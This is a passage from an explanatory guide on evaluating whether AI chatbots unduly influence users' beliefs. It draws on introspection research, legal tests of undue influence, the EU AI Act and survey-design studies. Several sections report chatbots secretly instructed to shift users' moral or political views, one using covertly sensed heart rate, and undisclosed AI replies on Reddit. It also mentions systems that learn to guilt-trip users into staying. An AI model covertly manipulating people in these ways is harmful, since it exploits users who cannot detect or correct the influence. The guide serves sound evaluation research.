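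The study had usable readings from 271 homes where someone remembered reading the messages. Over roughly the first month, homes that received the neighbour messages used 12.97 kilowatt-hours a day, compared with 14.17 in the other homes, or about 8% less. But residents gave those messages the lowest average rating for motivation, 1.76 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the environmental messages scored 2.07.

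The neighbour messages' advantage in electricity use was no longer statistically significant a month later, and only 46 homes in the analysis had received them. The gap in ratings was also unclear for some comparisons, since residents rated the neighbour messages about as motivating as the messages about money or the plain advice. The safer conclusion is that residents did not notice the neighbour messages had worked better, rather than that they were sure those messages had worked worst.

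A chatbot arguing for road pricing can use the same kind of influence by saying that most people in cities with a charge have come to support it. Someone persuaded by that claim would be responding to what other people think, but she could easily tell the evaluator that "the facts" convinced her, because it is also a statement of fact. The 70% in the invented test could include many people like her.

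### Defending an answer they never gave

Researchers can be certain that someone's explanation for a choice is confabulated if the person never made that choice, whereas they usually can't rule out that an explanation for a real choice is true. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then sometimes showed them the rejected face as if they had chosen it. People often failed to notice the switch, an effect known as choice blindness, and readily explained why they had preferred that face.

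Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether explaining a false answer could change what people think. They ran the same procedure with 140 people and then with another 232, recruiting the first group on a Swedish university campus:

1. Participants used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as a proposal to put the state back in charge of elementary schools.
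2. The software secretly moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale.
3. An experimenter went through four answers with each participant, including the two false ones. A random half of the participants only had to read out and confirm their answers, and the other half also had to explain them. Anyone could correct an answer.
4. Participants rated the statements again a few minutes later and once more about a week later.

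Participants corrected only about half of the false answers. They accepted the rest as their own, and those who had to explain their answers gave reasons for opinions opposite to the ones they had marked. Their later ratings also moved towards the false answers. The estimates below combine both experiments and cover only the false answers that participants accepted.

| | Shift after a few minutes, on a 100-point scale | Shift after a week |
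|---|---|---|
| Confirmed the false answer | about 20 points | about 10 points |
| Confirmed and explained it | about 30 points | about 20 points |

People who gave reasons changed their views more, and the difference was still there a week later. Both groups' shifts shrank by about 10 points over that week, so the shift did not fade more slowly among people who gave reasons.

The comparison is also weaker evidence about the effect of giving reasons than it seems. In both experiments, participants who had to explain their answers corrected about 10 percentage points more of the false ones. Those who explained a false answer and still accepted it may have held weaker views to begin with, which would make them easier to move. Counting every false answer, corrected or not, avoids this problem because it keeps the two groups as they were randomly assigned. By that count, giving reasons added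 only about 3 points a few minutes later, and neither experiment could rule out chance as the cause. Explaining answers the software had not changed did not move people's views either.

It still makes sense to measure the outcomes before asking "why?", since this takes no extra work. A participant who has just been persuaded to support road pricing has held her new opinion for only a few minutes, so she may be more like the people with false answers than the people with genuine ones. Justifying that opinion before she rates the plan could strengthen her support for it. The control group would not remove this error, because people who chatted about cooking have no change of mind to explain.

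If the evaluator plans another rating some weeks later, asking for reasons at the end of the first session could affect that rating too. The evaluator can wait until after the final rating, although people will remember less by then. The evaluator can also ask only a random half of the participants at the first session and compare their later ratings with everyone else's.

### The case for self-report

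As early as 1978, the psychologists Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of the experiments used inappropriate statistical tests. When Smith and Miller reanalysed the job-applicant experiment, they found clear evidence that the readers did have some access to what had influenced them. The correlations in that experiment compare group averages for only five details, so they can't show whether a particular reader knew what had influenced her. Smith and Miller wanted researchers to ask when people have access to their mental processes, rather than whether they do.

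Newell and Shanks raised a different objection to the stockings result in a 2014 critical review. Shoppers probably looked at the pairs from left to right and tended to favour the last one they examined. In that case, a pair's position mattered only because it determined the order, and a shopper who said she had picked the pair that seemed best was describing her decision reasonably well. More generally, they argued that many researchers claim to find unconscious influences because they ask participants about awareness too late or ask about the wrong thing.

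Nisbett and Wilson agree with Ericsson and Simon about a good deal, although Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats their dispute as typical of how polarised opinions about introspection had become. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are paying attention to, what they are feeling and what they intend, and say that their experiments did not test what people could report if interrupted mid-thought. Ericsson and Simon's defence of verbal reports rests mainly on reports of that kind, in which people think aloud during a task. They are much more cautious about asking people to explain themselves, because working out an explanation can change the thinking under study.

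An evaluator could ask some participants to think aloud while they read the chatbot's replies. If a participant says "I didn't realise so many of those cars were just passing through", she has noticed the claim and found it new. Her comment is better evidence than what she recalls afterwards, but it doesn't show that the claim changed her view. Thinking aloud might also make people more critical of what they read, so the evaluator should use other participants to measure how much the chatbot changes people's views.

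Some of the best evidence for self-report comes from choices between options that differ in several ways, such as cars with different prices, looks and fuel consumption. Researchers can estimate from a series of choices how much weight someone gave each feature, then compare those weights with the ones she reports. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, the average correlation between estimated and reported weights ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly identified the whole method they had used to choose, two to three times as many as expected by chance. A group of decision scientists had predicted that people would know much less about their weights.

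These results are good evidence that people sometimes know why they choose things. But a buyer comparing cars can see the price and expects it to matter. People talking with a chatbot aren't given a list of possible influences, and it may not occur to them that its friendliness could affect their opinion of a traffic charge.

Putting the two sides together, reports of cause should be more accurate when:

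- the person noticed the real cause, and it is the kind of thing people expect to have that effect;
- few other likely causes are available to blame or credit;
- the researcher asks soon afterwards;
- the person was following rules that she had learned, as a mechanic does when working out why a car won't start.

People can be confident about what changed their minds and still be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to feel sure of a cause whenever it was memorable and plausible, whether or not it had any effect. Honest reports can also be inaccurate. Wilson and Dunn conclude in *Self-Knowledge* that people more often lack self-knowledge because much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness than because they push unwanted thoughts out of mind. Promising participants anonymity may make them more willing to say embarrassing things, but it can't help them report something they don't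 know.

Training people to direct their attention inwards might make their reports more accurate, and *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* proposes testing this against objective evidence. For example, people tend to like things more when they have seen them before, but they typically don't report this influence. If they began to report it after training, that would suggest that attention can bring it into awareness. Even if the training worked, most chatbot users will not have had it.

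In the road-pricing test, the 5% who mentioned the chatbot's manner may be only a fraction of those it affected, but the evaluator can't find the rest by asking everyone directly whether its friendliness made a difference. Nisbett and Wilson ran a power saw outside a room where students were watching a film, then asked whether the noise had affected their ratings of the film. The noise had no detectable effect, but 55% of the students said it had lowered at least one rating. Asking about something people hadn't noticed can make it seem like a plausible influence, and they may then report it whether or not it affected them.

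### What chatbot users notice

Researchers sometimes conclude that people are unaware of an AI system's influence, but this can mean three things. People may not notice that the system is trying to influence them. They may notice the attempt but not that their view has changed. Or they may know that their view has changed but name the wrong cause.

One of these failures can occur without the others. The students in the busing experiment heard someone argue against them but didn't notice that their own opinions had changed. The residents of San Marcos knew that the messages on their doors were meant to make them save energy, but didn't recognise which kind worked best. An evaluator who wants to know what users notice should therefore ask them separately whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them, how far their opinions moved, and what moved them. The evaluator can check the first answer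 against the chatbot's instructions and the second against before-and-after ratings, but can check the third only with an experiment.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) concluded that their participants were unaware of the attempt to persuade them. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate, from 1 to 9, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who was bad at her job. Participants then discussed half of the acts, for five minutes each, with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if their first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. For the other acts, a second chatbot talked with them about neutral subjects.

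| Average rating of immorality | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot discussed something else | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The shifts were still there after two weeks. Teng and colleagues say they grew stronger over that time, but the further movement after the first session was not statistically significant. The steady ratings in the control condition don't rule out regression to the mean. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, the same directions they would drift anyway. In the control average, which combines high and low ratings, those drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues say additional analyses excluded this explanation.

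Their evidence about awareness is much less direct. Participants rated the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one as about equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers inferred from this that participants had not noticed the attempt to persuade them. They don't report asking participants whether the chatbot was trying to change their minds. Someone could realise that a chatbot is trying to persuade her and still find it no more convincing than one that chats about cats and dogs. The ratings do show that a chatbot can change people's judgements without seeming especially convincing to them, so an evaluator can't use a convincingness score to measure influence.

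An attempt to persuade may be harder to notice when the AI system is helping with a task rather than arguing. Teng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which slanted AI writing assistants shifted users' attitudes on social issues, even when the users had received an explicit warning about the slant. Because of that warning, failing to notice the attempt probably does not fully explain the effect. People can know that a tool is slanted without knowing which of their opinions it has affected.

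*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied an influence that people could hardly have detected. Each of the 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against an opinion the participant had chosen. In two conversations, the chatbot received the participant's heart rate and pupil size, and was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. The researchers told participants about the sensing only after the second conversation.

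Before then, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. They had noticed a difference without knowing its cause. Across all four conversations, excluding three that began from a neutral opinion, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with sensing and 12 of 46 without. The chatbot always received the signals and the instructions to adapt together, so the experiment cannot show which of them made the difference. It also asked fewer questions when sensing was on, and its more assertive style may have contributed.

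After participants learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions did not shift correspondingly less. Disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the chatbot could explain the lower ratings. Knowing about the sensing did not necessarily help people recognise it. One participant said they knew the chatbot was using the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Another thought the chatbot's points were quite valid but said these had not changed their mind.

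## Choosing a standard for undue influence

A chatbot's friendliness is improper under some standards of undue influence and harmless under others. The evaluator in the invented road-pricing test therefore has to choose a standard, preferably one that doesn't depend on people knowing what changed their minds.

### Four standards

Philosophers have proposed many accounts of manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) covers most of them. For an evaluator, these accounts reduce to four main standards.

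| Influence is undue if | What the evaluator has to find out |
|---|---|
| it bypasses or impairs the person's reasoning | how the influence worked, and whether it left the person with false beliefs or unwarranted emotions |
| the influencer hides its purpose | what the operator told the chatbot to do, and what users knew about it |
| it harms the person's interests | how the person fared afterwards, and how they would have fared otherwise |
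| it exploits power over the person | how far the person already trusted or depended on the chatbot, and what it did with that trust |

Bypassed reasoning is the hardest of these to observe. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits subliminal messages, but not nagging or guilt trips, which are hard to miss. It may also be too broad. The shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right didn't know that position had affected them, and people often overlook influences like that. An evaluator who treats every unnoticed influence as undue will condemn a lot of ordinary conversation.

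Robert Noggle instead defines manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, too much attention to something unimportant, or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Pressure gets people to act against their better judgement, as when someone signs a petition for road pricing just to stop a chatbot nagging them. The evaluator can check for some of these mistakes without asking people what changed their minds. For example, a short quiz after the conversation would show whether participants had come to believe false congestion figures. Unsuitable emotions are harder to assess, because someone has to decide how guilty a driver should feel about traffic.

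Philosophers also disagree about whether the belief or emotion has to be faulty in fact or only in the influencer's opinion. The factual version is more practical for chatbots because it is very unclear what a chatbot's opinion is.

A hidden purpose is the easiest thing to check, because the evaluator can compare the operator's instructions with what users knew about them. But under this standard, a teenager who openly nags for a new phone isn't exerting undue influence. A chatbot with secret instructions to support road pricing is, even if it argues only with accurate figures and sound reasoning.

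Sometimes there is no purpose to hide. For example, a system that learns to keep people on a website may start making them feel guilty for leaving, though nobody chose that method. Some philosophers would call this manipulation, and others would say it only resembles manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the possibility that such a system is manipulative if its designers took too little care to prevent this behavior. An evaluator could judge how much care they took from the company's training and testing records.

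Few philosophers think that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, since most think it still seems wrong to trick people for their own good. A harm standard also requires judging what is good for the person. This is fairly easy when a chatbot sells someone a worthless investment, but much harder when a driver comes to support a road charge that will cost her money and may shorten her commute.

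Patricia Greenspan argues that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship, which vary between relationships. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes the drug to stay on good terms with her. A stranger's disappointment would have mattered much less to the patient. To use this standard, the evaluator has to measure trust and dependence before the influence begins, because persuasion can produce trust.

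### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm done by the process of manipulation from harm done by its outcome. In their view, manipulation always causes process harm because it undermines a person's ability to think a decision through. It causes outcome harm only if it changes what the person believes or does and the change is bad for them.

An evaluator who measures only process harm or only outcome harm will miss some cases. If a chatbot invents a deadline for commenting on the road-pricing plan and the user ignores it, there is process harm but no outcome harm. If the chatbot argues honestly and the user supports a plan that leaves her worse off, the outcome is bad even though nobody has manipulated her.

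Akbulut and colleagues measure process harm by the frequency of manipulative cues, and outcome harm by changes in belief and behaviour. The second measure is a loose substitute for harm. They call it "persuasive efficacy" because fair arguments may account for some of the change, and a change of mind needn't be bad for anyone. They have good reason to use it, since researchers can't ethically cause participants real harm. But an evaluator who reports an 11-point change as 11 points of harm hasn't shown that people are worse off.

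### How courts manage without reliable testimony

Courts have dealt with undue influence for centuries, often in cases where everything important happened in private. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided eight appeals involving wives who had put up their share of the family home as security for their husbands' business debts. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion the other judges supported, wrote that influence is undue when the consent it produces "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will". He thought a more precise definition was impossible.

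The person who alleges undue influence has to prove it, but she can usually do so without direct evidence of pressure. She can show that she trusted the other person with her affairs, or that he had gained some ascendancy over her, and that the transaction needs explaining because ordinary motives don't readily account for it. The court can then infer undue influence unless the other side produces satisfactory evidence against it.

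Courts don't infer undue influence from trust alone. Lord Nicholls pointed out that they would otherwise have to be suspicious of every Christmas present from a child to a parent. In some relationships, including those between parent and child, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient, courts presume that one side has influence over the other. Even then, they infer that the influence was abused only if something about the transaction is unusual.

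Lord Nicholls illustrated the method with *Bainbrigge v Browne*, a case from 1881. An impoverished father had persuaded his inexperienced children to pledge property they were due to inherit as security for his mortgage debts. The reasoning went roughly like this:

1. The children were not yet fully independent of their father, so he had influence over them.
2. They had pledged their own future property to cover his debts, and none of them seemed to know much about business. This called for an explanation.
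3. The judge had no direct evidence of undue pressure, but these circumstances allowed him to infer it. It was now up to the father to show that the children had acted freely.
4. The father produced no evidence and didn't even come to court, so the children won.

The judge relied on facts that an outsider could check, and on the silence of the person best placed to offer another explanation, so he didn't need the children's accounts of why they had signed.

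California's elder-abuse law gives courts a fuller list of things to look for. *Undue Influence* (Quinn and Heisler, 2019) reports that a 2010 study found four features shared by legal and social-work writing on the subject. California adopted a new definition in 2014, and the current statute (Public.Law, *CA Welf and Inst Code Section 15610.70*) requires courts to consider all four features. The table below applies them to the 1881 case, where they had no legal force, and to the invented test.

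| Factor | The father and his children | The road-pricing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The person's vulnerability, such as illness, isolation or dependency | Inexperienced and partly under his control | Varies, but few people will depend on a chatbot after one conversation |
| The influencer's apparent authority, such as that of a relative or lawyer | He was their father | It may seem expert, but has no formal role |
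| Tactics, such as haste, secrecy or claims of expertise | No direct evidence | The transcripts record them |
| Fairness of the result | They risked their inheritance for his debts | Support rose by 11 points, and nobody has lost anything yet |

To judge fairness, a court may look at how far the result departs from what the person previously intended, which is a kind of before-and-after comparison. As in England, an unfair result needs support from other evidence, since FindLaw's text includes a rule that it is not enough by itself to prove undue influence. The California Elder Justice Coalition's *Undue Influence* describes a screening tool that helps social workers look for all four factors when they suspect that someone is exploiting a client.

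The English method would suit some chatbot cases well. Suppose a lonely man talks to a companion chatbot every day for a year, then spends most of his savings on gifts and upgrades that its maker sells. He trusted the chatbot, and the spending calls for an explanation. The company has the chatbot's instructions, its test results and a record of every conversation, while he has only his memory, so it is reasonable to ask the company to explain.

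The road-pricing test is a poor fit. Participants have had one conversation with a chatbot they have no special reason to trust. Ordinary persuasion also tends to produce a moderate change of opinion after someone hears one side of an argument, so such a change doesn't call for an explanation the way a pledged inheritance does. The English cases concern transactions, which, unlike opinions, a court can cancel.

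Courts also have to infer cause and impropriety from the same circumstances, because they can't repeat the signing without the alleged influencer present. An evaluator can repeat the conversation with other people and change one thing about it. The experiment can then establish the cause, and the legal factors can help the evaluator judge whether the influence was proper.

Lord Nicholls warned that a person can fully understand what they are agreeing to, perhaps after taking outside advice, and still be acting under undue influence. Similarly, a participant who gets full marks in a quiz about a road pricing plan has shown that she understands the plan, but not that the chatbot influenced her fairly.

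### What the EU's ban requires

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain kinds of harmful manipulation. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* list four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply.

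| Element | The Commission's explanation | Causal evidence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it | This covers both the system's provider and organisations that use it | No |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | No human has to intend this, because a system can learn such techniques in training | Mostly not, since design records and transcripts can reveal the technique |
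| The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour | They substantially reduce people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have | Yes |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and may fall on someone else | Yes |

The Commission also requires a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour and from that behaviour to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats this link as a fifth condition.

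A decision that someone "otherwise wouldn't have" made is one for which Y(1) differs from Y(0), so a randomised experiment is the natural way to look for it. But the 11 points in the invented test include the effect of every fair argument the chatbot made, so they cannot show what any manipulative technique added. To measure that, the experiment has to compare two versions of the road-pricing chatbot that differ only in the technique.

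Even that comparison wouldn't show that the technique impaired anyone's ability to decide, since better information can also change people's minds. The evaluator would need to measure separately whether people understood their options. According to the European Commission, an informed decision also involves understanding how the AI system may be affecting one's behaviour. Few people could fully meet that requirement, because people usually notice little of what influences them. The evaluator would do better to test whether the technique reduced people's understanding than whether their understanding was complete.

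Experiments are less useful for establishing the link to significant harm, because researchers can't ethically let participants come to serious harm just to measure it. The Commission, however, accepts sufficient indications that harm is likely, even if none has happened yet. It also tells authorities to consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, or on particular individuals where a system tailors its manipulation to them. An average treatment effect is evidence about the group, but not about those individuals.

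The harm requirement excludes a lot of manipulation. If the road-pricing chatbot had made people feel guilty about driving and their support had risen by 11 points, it would be hard to identify any significant harm, so this ban would probably not apply, though other EU laws might. The Commission also excludes a companion chatbot whose human-like, emotionally responsive design makes it more engaging, provided it isn't reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. A companion whose design makes users dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour, could fall under the ban. The ban is therefore a poor general standard for an evaluator, who will often want to detect undue influence before it causes significant harm.

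### How developers define it

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite documents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI that refer to manipulation or related ideas, but say that standards for evaluating manipulation are still at an early stage. Google itself has published more than one definition of harmful manipulation.

The study by Akbulut and colleagues defines harmful manipulation by the method of influence, whatever the result. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company's announcement of the study, describes it as exploiting people's emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. Suppose a chatbot invents a deadline to get someone to book a medical check-up she needs. This is harmful manipulation under the study's definition but not under King's, because the choice is good for her.

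King also describes an exploratory threshold in the company's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models. The threshold is meant to identify models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. Because it concerns capability, a very persuasive model could reach it without manipulating an ordinary user, while a less capable model that regularly lied to users might remain below it. If a developer announces that its model passed a test for harmful manipulation, readers need to know which of these definitions the test used.

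### Whether it is improper to persuade people by being likeable

Evaluators will probably disagree most about warmth and emotion. On a strict view, these are improper ways to change someone's mind, because liking a chatbot is not a reason to support road pricing. Claudia Mills argues that manipulators treat reasons as tools for changing minds and will use a bad one if it works. A company that makes its chatbot friendly only because friendliness raises support for road pricing seems to be doing this, since it would presumably have made the chatbot cold if that had worked better.

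The strict view also rules out much influence that seems harmless, such as dressing up for a job interview or using graphic pictures to remind smokers of dangers they already know about. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation is common and often benign, for instance in courtship, and that a person who values her autonomy would not necessarily reject it. Shlomo Cohen thinks small manipulations help people get along. The law also allows some influence of this kind. The European Commission accepts that lawful persuasion can appeal to emotions, as long as it is transparent and accurate, and Lord Nicholls thought it natural for a husband to exaggerate the prospects of his business a little.

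These comparisons are less reassuring about chatbots than they seem. An interviewer knows that applicants dress up and can allow for it, but someone who doesn't suspect that a chatbot's tone is affecting her opinion of a traffic charge has no reason to allow for that.

A more moderate view is that influence through liking is improper only if the person would reject it on reflection. One participant might keep talking with the chatbot because she enjoys it, and then be persuaded by accurate congestion figures. She probably wouldn't mind learning that its friendliness had kept her there. Another might agree with the chatbot because she doesn't want to disappoint it, and feel foolish when she realises this. The strict view counts both as improperly influenced, but the moderate view counts only the second, which seems right.

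One weakness of this standard is that a strong enough influence can also change how people reflect on that influence, as critics of the Unification Church believed had happened to its contented members. This is less of a worry after one conversation than after a year with a companion chatbot. But even after one discussion, the students in the busing experiment misremembered their earlier opinions, and someone who thinks she has always supported road pricing will see nothing to reconsider.

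The evaluator should tell people how the chatbot influenced them and then have them rate the plan again, rather than ask whether they would still agree if they knew. The hypothetical question asks them to predict an opinion they don't yet hold, while the second rating only requires them to report what they believe.

For a single conversation about politics, the moderate view is better, because the strict view would also count a canvasser's politeness as undue influence. If people have come to depend on a chatbot, the evaluator should add the relationship standard, because their own reflection is then less independent of the chatbot. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature of an influence that people object to and asking whether influence of that kind is a problem, which doesn't require defining "manipulation" first. The road-pricing evaluator could specify in advance that any part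 of the 11 points counts as undue if it depends on false claims, or if people abandon it once they know what the chatbot was doing.

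## Measuring how far beliefs and behaviour moved

An evaluator can't judge whether a chatbot's influence was undue without knowing how much influence it had. Asking people afterwards whether the conversation changed their minds is the quickest way to find out, but their answers can be unreliable. Pollsters routinely ask questions like this, and when researchers compared the answers with experimental results, people were often wrong about which way their views had moved, let alone how far.

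### Why "did this change your mind?" fails

In 2017, a polling firm asked 575 registered voters in Alabama whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support Roy Moore, the Republican candidate for the US Senate. 29% said "more likely", which appalled many commentators. Graham and Coppock suggest, more charitably, that these people supported Moore anyway and had no other way to say so.

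Response substitution means answering a different question from the one the researcher asked. Someone who liked a restaurant's service but hated its food may rate the service as terrible because she wants to complain about the food. Similarly, people asked how much their support has changed often report their current level of support instead.

Graham and Coppock tested this by asking a random group of people how much they supported a politician or policy before asking whether some new information had changed their support. If people were using the second question to express their support, giving them an earlier chance to do so should reduce the change they reported. Adding the earlier question cut the share reporting any change by 10 percentage points. The drop was larger among Democrats and Republicans than among independents, who may have had less allegiance to express.

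Suppose a participant in the invented road-pricing test rates the plan at 90 both before and after the conversation, then says she has become "much more supportive". She probably means that she supports it a lot. An evaluator who counts her as persuaded would credit the chatbot with an opinion she already held. She may still be partly right, because she could now hold the same opinion more firmly. The evaluator can check by asking how certain she is before the conversation and again afterwards.

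Response substitution can also make an influence appear to polarise people. When Graham and Coppock showed people a list of provisions in a 2017 tax law, 58% of Democrats said it made them less supportive of the law and 70% of Republicans said it made them more supportive. In an experiment using the same list, the effects in both parties were small enough to be due to chance. An evaluator who relied on the change question could conclude that a chatbot had polarised a city over road pricing when it had moved supporters and opponents in the same direction.

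### Asking what people would have thought otherwise

Graham and Coppock call the usual question the change format, and propose a replacement called the counterfactual format. The researcher first asks for the person's present view, then asks how she would have answered had she not heard the information. The researcher does the subtraction:

reported effect = present rating − imagined rating without the information

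This lets people express their support and spares them from making the comparison themselves. But the second rating is still a guess about a situation that never happened.

To test how accurate the two formats were, Graham and Coppock used information that few people would already know. In one case, participants read a short profile of Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator from Minnesota, and a random half also read that a fellow legislator had accused him of sexual harassment.

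| Effect of the accusation on support for Cornish | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Change format: said "less likely" to support him | 87% | 24% |
| Change format: said "no change" | 11% | 57% |
| Counterfactual format, on a 7-point scale | −0.49 | −1.07 |
| Experiment, on a 7-point scale | +0.02 | −2.01 |

Answers in the change format suggested that the accusation hurt Cornish among Democrats and mattered much less to Republicans, but the experiment found the opposite. Democrats were probably using the question to say that they disliked him, and they may have had little support left to withdraw. Answers in the counterfactual format correctly showed which party had moved more, but they overstated the change among Democrats and understated it among Republicans.

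Graham and Coppock made 20 such comparisons, covering ten pieces of information and two parties. The change format gave the wrong direction for the effect in 12 of them, no better than guessing, while the counterfactual format gave the wrong direction in three. Some of these errors were nearly unavoidable, because many of the real effects were close to zero and their direction was largely due to chance. The samples were also small: eight of the ten pieces of information came from a survey of 417 people, so only a few dozen people in each party answered in the change format.

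Graham and Coppock originally played down the counterfactual format's three errors, saying that in each case neither the guess nor the experimental result could be distinguished from zero. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)* corrects this to two of the three. The exception is Cornish's support among Democrats, who believed the accusation had lowered it by about half a point when the experiment found no effect. The other corrections, to swapped column headings and two slightly misstated numbers, don't change the paper's conclusion. But the Cornish case shows that a whole group of people can be clearly wrong about what they would otherwise have thought.

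The counterfactual format is most useful when an experiment is impossible. In June 2023, prosecutors charged Donald Trump with mishandling classified documents. Within weeks, more than 90% of Americans had heard about the charges, so researchers could no longer find a group who hadn't. In *Did Trump’s Indictments Rally His Base?*, Barari, Coppock and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 5,000 Americans to answer in one format or the other.

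In the change format, 43% of Republican primary voters said that the indictment made them more likely to vote for Trump in the primary, and 16% said less likely. In the counterfactual format, they put their chance of voting for him at 64.1% on average, and guessed that it would have been 65.7% without the indictment. The change format suggests that the indictment helped him, whereas the counterfactual format suggests that it hurt him slightly. Response substitution is easy to see in the answers from Democratic primary voters. In the change format, 60% said the indictment made them less likely to vote for Trump in the general election. In the counterfactual format, they put their chance of voting for him at about 11% with the indictment and 10% without it, so they had very little support to lose.

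Barari and colleagues couldn't check either format against an experiment, so the 1.6-point fall is only what voters believed had happened. An evaluator should treat counterfactual answers about a chatbot the same way. They are worth collecting from people who have used a chatbot for months and never rated their views beforehand, but the evaluator has better evidence in the road-pricing test.

### The same fault in AI research

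Some studies of AI persuasion also rely on people reporting that they changed their minds. The best-known took place on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that convince them to reconsider. For four months from November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there without telling users, and counted the deltas those replies received.

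Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports these results:

| Who or what wrote the reply | Share of replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI that also had guesses about the poster's age, sex, politics and so on | 18% |
| AI that had only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on earlier replies that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Ordinary users | 3% |

The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. But a delta is a poster's own report of a changed opinion, and nobody measured the posters' opinions before or after. Some posters may give a delta for a good point that didn't change their opinion. In one example the researchers reproduce, the poster thanks someone for raising factors she had ignored, without saying she has given up her view. Deltas also record movement in only one direction, so a reply that hardened someone's opinion would count the same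 as one that had no effect.

The comparison with people has a separate problem because the researchers did not randomly assign any posts to human repliers. Ordinary users chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make, while the researchers' software skipped posts that needed recent knowledge and picked the best of 16 drafts. The researchers did randomly assign posts to the three kinds of AI reply, so the difference between 18% and 9% is good evidence that one kind earned more deltas than another. But they dropped posts that users later deleted, which reduced their sample from 1,061 to 478. If posters were more likely to delete a post after one kind of AI reply than after another, even this comparison could be wrong.

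The experiment did have the advantages that the posters were unpaid, had chosen their own topics and didn't know that anyone was studying them. But this secrecy prevented the researchers from asking for ratings before and after, and it caused a scandal. The forum's moderators called the experiment unauthorised. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval of the study but said the lead researcher had received a warning. The researchers abandoned the study after the backlash, as The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reported.

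Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had participants' consent but used a similar outcome in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. They had 770 Italians discuss a topic with an AI system once a week for four weeks, and after each conversation asked how much it had changed their views. Many participants reported a fair amount of change, yet most of those who were highly convinced of their initial arguments remained so. Participants who trusted AI more also reported more change. AI may be better at persuading trusting people, as the title suggests, or trusting people may just be more willing to say that AI influenced them. It is hard to tell which, because the study had no control group and no rating from before the first conversation.

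### Before the conversation

The evaluator's first step is to record what people believe before anyone tries to persuade them, so that they don't have to recall it later. Several questions are better than one, because a misread word or a careless click then matters less. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) averaged three 0–100 ratings of each policy, using the same three before and after the dialogue.

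The first rating can distort the results because it tells people what the study is about and may make them want to appear consistent. To reduce this, the evaluator can hide the road-pricing question among questions about parks, schools and bins, or ask it a few days earlier. If the evaluator changes the wording between the two ratings, the mistake will probably show up as a sudden jump in the control group's ratings, which should otherwise barely change.

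The evaluator next assigns participants to groups at random, so that the groups are alike at the start. This should happen as late as possible, so that few people drop out between assignment and the conversation. In the comparison with human experts, software assigned each participant on arrival. People assigned to a human persuader sometimes had to wait for one to become free, and some never got a partner. That could have left unusually patient people in the human group, but the researchers found that neither the waiting nor the failed matches altered the AI's advantage. The evaluator can look for such problems by comparing the groups' first ratings, ages and sizes. In the invented test, both groups start at 50. If one had started at 50 and the other at 58, the evaluator should suspect a software fault before attributing the difference to chance.

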